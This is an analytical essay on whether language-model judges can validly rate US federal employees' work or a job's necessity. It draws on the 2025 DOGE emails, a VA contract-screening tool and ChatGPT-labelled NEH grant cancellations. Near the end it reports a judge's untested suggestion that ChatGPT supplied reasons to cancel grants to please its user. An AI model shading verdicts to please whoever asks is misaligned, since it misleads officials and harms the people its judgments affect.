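# The validity of language models as judges of public employees' work and worth

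## What it means for a language model to judge a public employee

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. It becomes a judge of an employee when someone gives it a work report, such as a few lines on what the employee did last week, and tells it to rate the work or say whether the government needs the job. A model used this way is called a model judge or, in the research literature, an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). Whether a government could rely on such verdicts and dismiss people because of them became a practical question in the United States in February 2025.

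### The five-bullets email

On Saturday 22 February 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, emailed the whole federal workforce under the subject line "What did you do last week?" OPM asked employees to reply by the end of Monday with about five bullet points, copy in their manager, and leave out classified information, links and attachments. Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting initiative known as the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had announced the email on his platform X shortly before. He wrote that "failure to respond will be taken as a resignation", but OPM left that threat out of the email.

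On the Monday, NBC News cited three unnamed sources who said that the replies would go into a large language model, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". The sources said this was also why links and attachments were banned. The story appeared on NBC Bay Area as *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*. Musk denied the report the same day. "No LLM needed here," he wrote in a post quoted in Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses*. He said the email was "basically a check to see if the employee had a pulse" and could answer a message.

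Agencies gave their staff contradictory orders about the email asking for their accomplishments. Officials at Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy told workers not to reply, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), while the Department of Transportation told its staff to answer. The health department first required replies, then passed on softer guidance from OPM with a warning that "malign foreign actors" might read whatever employees sent. OPM told agencies on the Monday that replies were voluntary and that silence was not resignation. Musk wrote that evening that a second failure to reply would mean termination. Megerian, Gomez Licon and Lee (2025), in *Federal workers start to get a new email demanding their accomplishments*, reported that fewer than half of federal workers had answered the first email, by the White House's count, and that a second one made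 the request weekly. The weekly requests continued until 5 August 2025, when Scott Kupor, by then OPM's director, ended the programme, saying managers already had other ways to know what their staff were doing.

What happened to the replies in between is only partly known. The most reliable source is the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025), an interim report on the security of the system behind the emails. The auditors describe scripts, run from one specialist's workstation, that sent the emails and analysed the responses. The system parts they list include the workstation, Microsoft Office 365 and an Azure messaging service, but no language model. "Analysed" could mean anything from counting the replies to judging each one.

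FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets 'five bullets' emails for federal workers* reports that Kupor indicated in an interview that OPM had used artificial intelligence on the emails, though probably not for an in-depth analysis. This is the best evidence that some kind of AI processed the replies, since it comes from a named official with no obvious reason to volunteer it. But Kupor took over the agency only after the programme had started, and his remark doesn't specify which system OPM used or for what.

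Other evidence suggests that there was no systematic judging. Natanson, Siddiqui and Davies, in *The federal ‘5 things’ emails have fallen apart*, quote notes from a meeting that OPM held with agencies' personnel chiefs two days after the first email. When someone asked what would be done with the information, OPM's response, according to the notes, was "No plans". The same reporters also found a precedent that makes the NBC story easier to believe. A person familiar with the matter said that Twitter's leadership went back to employees' weekly update emails when choosing whom to lay off. As far as the account goes, people rather than a language model read those emails.

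In April, members of Congress asked the administration whether it had used AI "to make or recommend an employment decision about a federal employee", and for how many employees, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Beyer (2025). No public evidence shows that a model scored anyone's performance from the five bullets, rated a job with them or contributed to a dismissal. That absence deserves only moderate weight because OPM missed the due date on all eight of the auditors' information requests, answered six of them incompletely, and had officials interrupt both demonstrations of the system.

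The replies are slowly becoming public. SarkariForms' *'Political stunts' and 'efforts to humiliate'*, a repost of a Business Insider article, describes a first release of about 200, all from OPM staff. The nonprofit Citizens for Constitutional Integrity obtained them through a freedom of information lawsuit. Most were plain lists of the week's work. The nonprofit estimates that 2.9 million replies from across the government have not been released. A judge has ordered OPM to release about 250 of its staff's replies each month, so the remaining 3,000 or so would take about a year.

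### Sorting replies and judging people

The evidence that a language model was used is more specific for an earlier email. On 28 January 2025, OPM sent federal employees the "Fork in the Road" message, which offered them deferred resignation if they replied with the word "resign". About 75,000 accepted. A WIRED report, excerpted in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*, cites materials viewed by WIRED which show that DOGE affiliates inside OPM tested and used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify the replies and count the acceptances. The model appears to have run on local machines, so the emails probably did not leave them.

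The employee had already made the decision and stated it in the email, so this should not be counted as a first case of AI deciding who leaves the government. Any literate person could check the model's label by reading a doubtful reply or asking the sender. Mistakes could still hurt someone, for example if a sarcastic "I resign myself to staying" were filed as an acceptance, but the right answer was in the text. A verdict that someone's work is poor, or that a job is unnecessary, is about things outside the text, namely the cases the employee handled and what would go undone without the job. The five bullets are at best evidence about those things.

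Uses of a language model on employees' messages can be ranked by how large a conclusion the model must draw from the same few lines.

| Use | What the model returns | What a checker would compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Counting replies | Replied or not, accepted or declined | The email |
| Summarising | A shorter version of the report | The full report |
| Scoring performance | A grade for the person's work | The work done, set against the standards for the position |
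| Rating a job's necessity | A label such as "mission-critical" | What the agency would lose without the job |
| Recommending dismissal | A proposal to remove a named person | The evidence and the legal grounds for removal |
| Deciding dismissal | An outcome that takes effect | The same evidence and grounds, once the person has lost the job |

Musk's "pulse" check is on the lowest rung and the plan that NBC's sources described is on the fourth, though both would have used the same emails. An employee's five bullets do not show which use an agency intends. The February email did not state a use either, as the legal commentary site Just Security pointed out.

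The third and fourth rungs are easy to confuse because a low mark on either could lead to someone losing their job. But an employee's performance does not determine whether the agency needs the post, and an excellent employee may hold one it no longer needs. US federal practice treats the two separately. Agencies can remove an individual for unacceptable performance, or they can abolish positions through a reduction in force and then determine which employees to retain. If a model returns only a "keep or cut" label, readers cannot tell whether it reflects the employee's performance or the need for the post.

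Summarising is often harmless, but it can shape a verdict further up, since an official who reads only the summary sees only what the model kept. Natanson and colleagues report a similar process without AI in parts of the Defense Department, where a team lead condensed colleagues' bullet points for a supervisor, who condensed them again for someone higher. The line between recommending and deciding depends on what the official who signs does, which is why federal policy uses the test of whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision.

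### How a model judge works

The evaluator first writes a prompt, which is the instructions and material the model receives for one task. DOGE used prompts of this kind to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and ProPublica obtained them. A prompt for judging a work report contains at least the report and a criterion, such as "Rate from 1 to 5 how much this work supports the agency's mission, and give your reasons in two sentences." The evaluator may add other material, such as a position description or last year's goals.

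The model builds its answer one word or fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word or fragment that could come next, given the prompt and the answer so far, and the software picks one. The finished answer contains a score or a label, usually with a few sentences of justification, and an ordinary program can copy the score into a spreadsheet. For example, if a benefits examiner reports having cleared 31 disability claims and trained a new colleague, the model might return a score of 4 and a remark about reducing the backlog.

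That answer can sound well informed even when the model has very little information. Unless someone supplies the office's records or connects the model to them, the model cannot establish whether 31 claims is a lot for that office, whether the examiner decided them correctly, or whether the training took place. It relies instead on general patterns in its training text about how people describe productive work. The justification is generated text, like the score. It may be sensible without describing how the model produced the score, and any reasons written after the score cannot have influenced it.

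Evaluators ask several different things about such a score, and a good result on one does not carry over to the others.

Reliability is how consistently a report gets the same verdict when the measurement is repeated. If the same model, given the same prompt, gives the examiner's bullets a verdict of "needed" on Monday and "not needed" on Tuesday, it is unreliable for that report, and at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

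Validity is the degree to which evidence supports how a score is interpreted and used. If a judge gave every long report a high mark, its marks could be perfectly reliable and a decent measure of length, but they would not be a valid measure of performance. Because validity depends on the particular interpretation and use of a score, it makes little sense to call a model valid in general.

The five-bullets replies show how easily a score can measure something other than an employee's work. One Defense Department employee told Natanson and colleagues that most people he knew were sending a slightly altered copy of the same text each week. Some Agriculture Department staff answered in Russian. An employee at Housing and Urban Development sent 10 to 20 pages of nonsense generated by ChatGPT every week. A model could score these replies quite consistently, but the scores would probably reflect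 how willing each person was to go along with the exercise. A careful employee who kept replies vague to protect confidential drug applications, as one at the Food and Drug Administration did, might look idle.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred verdicts, about eighty of them should be right. If only sixty are, the model is overconfident, and an official who trusts the figure will act too readily. A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful as a judge. If 5% of an agency's staff do unacceptable work, and a model gives every employee a 5% chance of being one of them, its figures are perfectly calibrated but don't help identify those employees.

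### Present federal use

It is hard to tell from public sources how far US agencies already use AI to judge their own staff. The main source is the inventory of AI uses that agencies report each year to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. High-impact AI is the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. Government Executive's examples from the department are clinical data summaries, detection of unusual computer behaviour and a call-centre voice bot, none of which is close to staff appraisal.

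Those totals do not show how many entries, if any, concern performance management, and a low number would be weak evidence that such uses are rare. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) stresses that agencies fill in the inventory themselves, that some offices are unsure what to report, and that it leaves out whatever DOGE deployed. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of the risk information that OMB requires. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer flagged as high-impact in 2025. In more than half of these cases, agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency could say the same of a tool that summarises or scores work reports for a supervisor,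 and the tool would then appear in the inventory as routine office software.

AI is most likely to enter ordinary federal appraisal through a system that many agencies already use. OPM's *USA Performance* software takes a manager through the appraisal year, from setting goals and standards to progress reviews and the final rating. As of March 2026, more than 120 agencies used it for nearly 260,000 employees. In a memo of 27 August, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that OPM would keep introducing AI features across its suite of personnel tools, including USA Performance. The memo does not describe what the appraisal features will do. An accompanying post by OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, describes features only for the hiring tools.

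So the announcement could mean anything from a drafting aid for managers to a suggested rating. The same memo repeats OMB's rule that AI used to determine performance management, termination or recommended discipline is presumed high-impact, so an agency must document why a given tool is not. USA Performance already holds written standards for each position and a running record of accomplishments and feedback. A model used there could compare an employee's report with these, whereas the five bullets requested in the February email came with no criterion for judging them.

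## Deciding what a score on a work report is supposed to show

Suppose a model judge gives an employee's weekly report 2 out of 5. The score could mean that the report is vague, that the employee did little that week, that the employee is bad at the job, or that the agency could do without the job. These claims need different evidence, so the agency has to choose one before it can test whether the score is valid.

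Specialists in educational and psychological testing have disagreed about validity for a century, but one influential approach treats validation as checking an argument. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane asks evaluators to write out every inference that leads from a person's responses to the decision, along with its assumptions, and then to examine whether the argument is complete and the assumptions plausible. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. Kane adds that evidence for an interpretation of scores does not validate a use based on that interpretation. For example, an agency could show that its scores track performance and still have no case for dismissing employees who score low.

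*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, divides a validity argument into four inferences. For a work report, scoring turns the text into a mark. Generalisation treats that mark as typical of what the employee would get on other reports. Extrapolation infers performance in the real job from marks on reports, and the implications inference uses that performance to reach a decision. A dismissal depends heavily on the last two, which research on model judges has largely neglected. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies measurement theory to model judges, researchers have tested the judges' consistency extensively but paid much less attention to whether their scores measure the intended quality.

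Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" has come to mix two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether its use is justified. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition in the testing Standards, the joint guidelines of three US associations (AERA, APA and NCME). That definition treats interpretation and use as a single idea. A revision of the Standards is under way, and NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) had a session on its foundations. The dispute matters little here because the agency has to support both the meaning and the use of its scores on either view. Cizek's division is still useful for assigning the work, since a vendor could supply much of the evidence on what the scores mean, but only the agency can justify what it does with them.

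### The inferences between a report and a dismissal

An agency that reads a work report and dismisses the author because the job isn't worth keeping has made four inferences.

| Inference | Evidence it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| From the text to the work done | Case files, system logs or a colleague who saw the work | Classified or confidential work; an untypical week; fear of the reader |
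| From the work done to the quality of performance | Written standards for the position and an expert check of a sample of the work | Team output; work that succeeds when nothing happens; writing skill that passes for good work |
| From performance to the value of the position | A separate study of the job, covering legal duties, workload and who else could do it | Good employees in redundant posts; poor employees in vital ones |
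| From the value of the position to dismissal | Legal grounds and a check of other options, such as a transfer | A redundant post whose holder the agency needs elsewhere |

Strong evidence for one row does not support the others. If each of the four inferences held for 90% of employees, and the failures were unrelated, all four would hold for only about 66%.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives a similar example from hiring. An employer uses a model to predict how long applicants will stay, takes a short predicted stay as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and rejects the applicant. Even if the forecast is accurate, the employer has not measured diligence, because people also leave jobs over poor conditions or better offers. Nor has the employer shown that the rejection is justified.

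Test specialists distinguish measures that miss part of what they should capture from those that pick up something else. Work reports have both problems. The February email told employees to leave out classified information, so those with the most sensitive work had to send the least detailed reports. If six people draft a regulation, all six can truthfully write "helped draft the rule". Someone just back from leave, or in the slow month of a seasonal job, will look idle. Reading several months of reports would help with an unusual week but not with omitted classified work.

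Writing skill is a problem of the other kind, because it can affect a score meant to measure only the substance of the work. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* notes that models often conflate separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Human readers can make the same mistake, but if models also tend to favour machine-written text, their scores would be further distorted.

Employees write different reports when they fear how they will be judged. If they think a low score could get them fired, they have good reason to list whatever looks countable and to leave out failed attempts or an afternoon spent helping a colleague. A trial in which nothing is at stake would therefore be a poor guide to the scores an agency would get once employees knew the consequences.

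Even without fear, employees and their bosses see the same work differently. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) covering 115 samples and 37,752 people, found a correlation of only .22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, or .34 after statistical correction. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The figure doesn't transfer directly to a list of bullets, which isn't a self-rating. But employees choose the bullets by their own sense of what counts, which their supervisors may not share.

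### Work and worth

Unlike the other inferences, inferring a job's worth from a person's performance would be unsound however much evidence there was about performance. Performance is how well a person does a job, judged against its standards, while the job's worth is the difference between what happens when someone fills it and what would happen if nobody did.

A clerk may run a paper archive very well even though the agency has digitised every file in it. The only pharmacist at a rural clinic may be careless, but the clinic needs a better pharmacist and would be worse off with none.

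OPM's own appraisals provide a real case close to the archive clerk's. Kupor (2025), in *(Not) Managing Performance*, describes parts of the agency where employees earned the top rating of 5 on their individual objectives while their organisation missed its own. The employees may have done the wrong things well, which would explain a result that Kupor says "makes no sense". Some individual objectives at OPM had gone as long as ten years without review. This case of misaligned goals shows that employees can earn high marks for work that contributes little to what their organisation is trying to do, though it does not show that any of the posts were redundant.

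An employee's report on their own work contains little about what would happen if their job were cut. For example, each of the twelve staff on a helpline might report answering 200 calls a week. All those calls may matter, but the agency has to decide whether to employ twelve people or eleven, and that depends on how long callers wait and how much slack the other staff have. The employee may not know either of these things, and has an obvious interest in the decision.

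Psychologists have separate methods for studying jobs. In job analysis, people rate a job's tasks on scales such as frequency, importance and difficulty. Dierdorff and Wilson, in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, gathered 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. The ratings came from job holders, trained analysts and technical experts. A job's description is therefore also a measurement that needs checking. Job analysis covers only part of what an agency would want to know, because a task can be central to a job the agency no longer needs.

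### An invented report, read step by step

Imagine that a dam safety engineer at a federal water agency sends in these five bullets:

- Inspected the spillway gates at two dams and found no defects.
- Reviewed 14 months of seepage readings from a third dam and sent the regional office a memo.
- Worked with the team on the new emergency plan.
- Supported a security matter that I can't describe here.
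- Finished the annual ethics training. On leave Thursday and Friday.

The first inference is from the text to the work done. The engineer claims two inspections, a review and a memo in a three-day week, and an inspection log could confirm most of that. But no reader, human or machine, could tell from these lines whether "worked with the team" means writing the whole plan or sitting through one meeting, or whether the security matter took an hour or most of Wednesday.

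Quality is even harder to judge from the report. The engineer would write "found no defects" after carefully inspecting sound gates, but also after missing a crack. Someone could tell which happened by inspecting the gates again, but not by rereading the bullet. Similarly, the memo may have reported a leak early, or it may have been last year's memo with a new date.

Mukundan and colleagues express this problem in a short formula. Let *o* be everything an evaluator can observe, here the reports, and *z* the hidden quality, here whether the inspection was careful. Any rule for inferring quality from text, written q(z | o), gives a combined picture of reports and quality:

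p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Summing over all values of *z* gives the same p(o), the pattern of reports, whichever rule the evaluator chose. The evaluator could assume that 90% of engineers who report no defects were careful, or that 40% were, and either rule would fit the reports equally well. A million more reports would make the estimate of p(o) more precise but wouldn't favour either rule. Only a different kind of evidence, such as re-inspections, or an assumption defensible on other grounds could decide between them.

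The five bullets contain almost no information about the value of the position. They don't include whether the law requires these inspections, how many other engineers could do them, or what the agency would risk by doing fewer. Waiting to see what happens would not help much, because most dams that stand for another year would have stood without this engineer too. The agency would need to compare many dams with different inspection regimes. Even if it concluded that the post was redundant, it might still want the engineer at another site, and the bullets don't contain enough information to decide that either.

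### What a stronger model could and could not fix

A stronger model could still get more out of the engineer's bullets than a weaker one. It might give the review more weight than the ethics training because seepage can be an early sign of trouble in a dam. It might also flag the readings' 14-month span as needing an explanation, or give less credit for polished prose. Failures on these points are limits of the model, and better models may remove them.

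The condition of the gates is a limit of the information. A result in information theory called the data-processing inequality makes the point exactly. If the work can affect the verdict only through the report, then

I(work; verdict) ≤ I(work; report)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However good the model, its verdict can't contain more information about the work than the report does. The model does bring general knowledge, for instance about how often inspectors miss cracks. That may improve its guess about engineers on average, but it provides no new information about what this one did on Tuesday.

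Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much missing information matters to model judges. They asked three models, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, to find errors in machine-written text, with and without the source material that the text had to respect. On a set of answers whose errors people had marked, the most capable judge had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with it. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. On another benchmark, where chance is 0.5, the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

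One of their examples resembles the dam inspection. A system answered that it could not determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house from the passages it had retrieved, although they gave a price range. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs, presumably because the answer was fluent and suitably cautious. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the error.

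These were not work reports, and Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, rather than an independent institute. The theory behind the paper did badly, since only 32 of the 81 advance predictions they tested met their own standard. The direct comparisons are more convincing, and the direction of the effect probably carries over to work reports. Its size may not, because Kumar and colleagues could give the judge the missing passages, whereas much of an employee's work leaves no written record.

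### How well supervisors judge performance

Human judgements of performance are far from perfect. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996), a classic meta-analysis, found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employees' overall performance correlate at .52 on average. If ratings followed a bell curve, two supervisors who each split the same staff into a better and a worse half would agree on about 67% of people, compared with 50% by chance. They would agree less about the weakest staff, with only about a quarter of one supervisor's bottom 5% also appearing in the other's.

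Much of the disagreement seems to come from the individual rater. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two sets of more than 2,000 managers, each rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The raters' personal tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one set and 53% in the other. The performance of the person rated accounted for only 21% and 25%, and random error for most of the rest. The managers were rated for their own development, so the exact percentages may differ for ordinary staff or for ratings that affect pay.

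Later research has disputed both results. Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024), in *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability of supervisory performance ratings*, estimated agreement between supervisors at .65 across 132 samples. Their method keeps large studies from dominating the average, whereas one 1990 study by Rothstein supplied about three quarters of the people behind the older figure. They found agreement of .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for others, and advised against using one average for all jobs. An agency should therefore measure agreement among its own supervisors before comparing a model with them.

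Researchers disagree about what the differences between raters mean. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, also found large rater effects, which made up more than 49% of the variation, against more than 27% for general performance. But they point out that part of the rater effect may be real information. One supervisor may know an employee from meetings with clients and another from managing deliveries, and the employee may be better at one than the other. Counting even a moderate part of the rater effect as information raised their reliability estimates considerably. They had to take the size of that part from research on assessment centres, so nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement is useful. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes a related claim by Scullen and colleagues, that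 it makes little difference whether a rater is a boss, a peer or a subordinate.

Another problem with federal ratings is that nearly everyone gets a good one. Kupor reports that over 98% of OPM staff received 3 or more out of 5 in 2025. OPM policy denied annual bonuses to people with a 3, which gave managers a reason to give them a higher rating. The share of OPM's senior executives with a 5 fell from 63.1% to 21.2% in one year, after the agency announced a cap on high ratings. The executives' work probably did not get that much worse, so the ratings partly reflected the rules for giving them.

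### Whether it is enough to beat a supervisor

These figures support a serious reply to the worries about model judges. Agencies already rely on noisy and inflated human ratings, so a model would only need to be better than the supervisor, not perfect. The general principle is sound. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to measure things for research, argues that validation does not favor fallible humans over fallible AI and requires both to perform well against stated criteria. A model also has no team whose bonuses it could protect by inflating ratings.

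A model's agreement with itself is not comparable to the agreement between two supervisors, so a model that gives the same report the same score 95% of the time is not necessarily better than supervisors whose ratings correlate at .52. Viswesvaran and colleagues found that supervisors, too, were more consistent with themselves than with each other.

More importantly, the supervisor has usually seen things that the report omits. The engineer's supervisor may have read the memo, visited one of the dams, heard complaints from the regional office and known about the security matter. The supervisor's rating reflects this knowledge of the work as well as prejudice or mood. A model that reads only the bullets avoids the supervisor's prejudices but also lacks that knowledge.

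Random error in ratings is also easier to reduce than missing information, because averaging reduces it. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at .52 and their errors are independent, the standard formula for averaging raters gives a reliability of about .76 for the average of three supervisors. Averaging a hundred runs of a model on the same five bullets gives a steadier estimate of the model's score for those bullets, but it adds no information about the gates.

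An agency might try to settle the matter by checking the model's scores against supervisors' ratings. High agreement would be hard to interpret, because both could reflect something other than performance. Suppose that employees with favourable assignments write more impressive reports and also get better ratings. Mukundan and colleagues give the standard formula for what happens when an analyst leaves such a factor out:

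b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

Here b₁ is the apparent effect of the report's score (X₁) on the rating, β₁ is the score's effect when the analysis includes assignments (X₂), and β₂ is the effect of the assignments. With invented values of 0.2 for β₁, 0.5 for β₂ and 0.4 for the final ratio, the apparent effect is 0.4, twice what it should be. The agency would attribute the assignments' influence to the score, which would put employees with dull assignments at a disadvantage.

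A fairer test would give the supervisor and the model the same material, such as a sample of finished inspections and the written standards for them, and have independent experts re-examine the dams to check their judgments. The model could well prove more accurate, which would give the agency a good reason to use it for that task. A model could also do as well as a supervisor who manages sixty remote staff and knows them only through their weekly bullet points, but neither would have seen the work, so their equal performance would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

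## Writing the question and choosing what the model sees

Once an agency has decided what a score should mean, whoever writes the prompt chooses the criterion, decides whether to define its terms, picks the text the model will read and sets the answers it may give. Any of these choices can change who or what ends up on a list. Documents from two US cases in 2025 show how. In both, officials had a model judge contracts or grants, not people. The cases are good evidence of how prompts fail and what officials do with the output, but they don't measure how well a model would judge staff.

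### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

An executive order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, had about 76,000 contracts. DOGE gave the job to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government. ProPublica reports that he finished the first version of an AI tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the VA could supposedly do without them.

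The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice, first to extract basic facts such as the contract's number and total value, and then to decide whether it was munchable. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words, which in these contracts contain little more than summary information. OpenAI had models that could process over 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had already signed up for.

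The cut-off made parts of the prompt useless. Lavingia had told the model to flag contracts connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information was very unlikely to appear in a contract's first few pages. The prompt also covered whether prices were reasonable, but gave the model nothing to compare them with. A weekly report of five bullets would easily fit into 10,000 characters, but a year of reports might not. If the software kept only the beginning, an employee would get no credit for work done late in the year.

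The model also got contract values wrong. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Some errors came from outdated versions of contracts, and others from unrelated numbers on the page. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors, but the right values were already in public databases such as USASpending, so nobody needed a language model to find them. An agency assessing work reports should likewise take leave dates and case counts from its own records, not from a model's reading of a bullet point.

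The criterion was a bigger problem. Lavingia told the model to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and nearly every justification the model produced mentioned direct patient care in some form. The prompt didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain what would make a consultant necessary. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices, in one case because the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That is accurate but a poor reason to cancel, since a modern health system can't run for long without a network. If Lavingia had asked whether patient care would suffer without the contract, the same text would have supported keeping it. An agency that asked whether each job was "mission-critical" could make the same mistake about the people who run its payroll.

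In about a third of cases, the model flagged a contract on the grounds that VA staff could do the work themselves. The prompt left out facts about the department that were needed to judge whether they could. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and officials aimed to cut around 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff.

For one contract, the first pass returned "not found" for every field, but the second pass still labelled the contract munchable. The model's justification was that it had no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and assumed that the contract was for administrative services. In fact, the contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients, and it called the lifts "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The tool had treated missing information as a reason to cancel. With work reports, the same default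 would count against anyone who had to leave out classified work or who spent the week on leave.

Lavingia and other DOGE staff revised the prompt after seeing earlier results. ProPublica found that their clarifications dealt only with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one passage probably came from a session in which a colleague complained that the tool wasn't "being aggressive enough". If people correct only missed cancellations, each revision is likely to make the tool flag more contracts, whether or not it becomes more accurate. They would also need to check a random sample of the flagged contracts to see how many the VA needed.

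Lavingia told ProPublica in his defence that the VA ended no contract "without human review" and that he simply gave its employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top. He also said he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". The VA's press secretary said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

This is a reasonable defence in principle, because mistakes matter less when a tool only shows careful reviewers where to look first than when it makes the decision. It is less clear whether the defence holds here. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The tool may not have caused those cancellations, since the VA ended nearly 600 contracts overall and may have had other reasons. But many VA employees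 said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justifications to 255 characters. If the reviewers of his list worked under similar conditions, they would have had little chance to catch an error like the one about the ceiling lifts.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

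The second case involved a much shorter prompt. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the process, and neither had experience administering grants or reviewing humanities projects. Most of the details come from the lawsuits that followed, which Judge McMahon decided in New York on 7 May 2026 in the *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

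NEH staff had already rated each grant's connection with DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or "not applicable". Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those marked "not applicable", so he gave their descriptions to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" His prompt told ChatGPT to open with a yes or a no, add a short explanation, and keep the whole answer factual and under 120 characters.

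Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" made this worse, because almost anything can be related to an undefined idea. If someone asked whether the dam engineer's report related at all to non-essential work, the ethics training would be enough for a "yes". Fox had earlier searched the grant descriptions for a list of words that included "tribal", "equality" and "gay". That method was crude, but anyone could read the list and see what would trigger a match. With the ChatGPT prompt, the definition was inside the model, where no one could read it, and it could vary from one grant to the next.

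The required format gave ChatGPT no way to answer that a description was too short to judge. It also put the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to influence it. The 120-character limit left little room for reasons. The words "this project relates to DEI because it" would use up about a third of it.

Fox used the short project descriptions in a spreadsheet as source text. Cavanaugh confirmed that the two hadn't looked at any grant applications or project websites, and said he thought the spreadsheet's description was "thorough". By contrast, the NEH's usual process for awarding a grant involved expert panels, staff recommendations and a council review before the chair decided.

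The results were often absurd. One grant was for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT's explanation repeated part of the description, mentioned waste management and ended with "#DEI". Another was for digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, which ChatGPT said would promote diversity by "sharing valuable cultural heritage". ChatGPT also answered "yes" for a whaling museum's plan for a new pavilion with a whale skeleton, and its explanation repeated the word "inclusive" from the description. A model judging work reports could easily make the same mistake, picking up a fashionable or unfashionable word and missing what the employee did.

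McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the user. That is possible, but nobody tested it in the case. The wording of the requests alone could have produced much of the pattern. Someone could test this by running the same descriptions through the same model with a proper definition of DEI and comparing the answers.

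The prompt only partly decided which grants survived. Cavanaugh agreed that no grant related to DEI could be on the "keep" list, so a "yes" was enough to end a grant. But DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden, or less than 3%. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government cancelled as DEI-related, so roughly 400 others lost their funding without that label, and a "no" gave little protection. The NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. Much of what ChatGPT contributed was a written reason for cancellations that officials wanted anyway, so a better prompt would have produced more sensible labels but probably wouldn't have saved many grants.

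McDonald received the lists with a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the entries, and he testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. In an email on 1 April, he asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. The cancellation notices went out over McDonald's name, but this did not persuade McMahon that McDonald had made the decision. When lawyers later showed him some of the rationales, McDonald said that one of them "mischaracterizes the grant". He might have objected sooner, or more firmly, if the column had been labelled as text that a chatbot wrote from a short summary.

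### What the court decided

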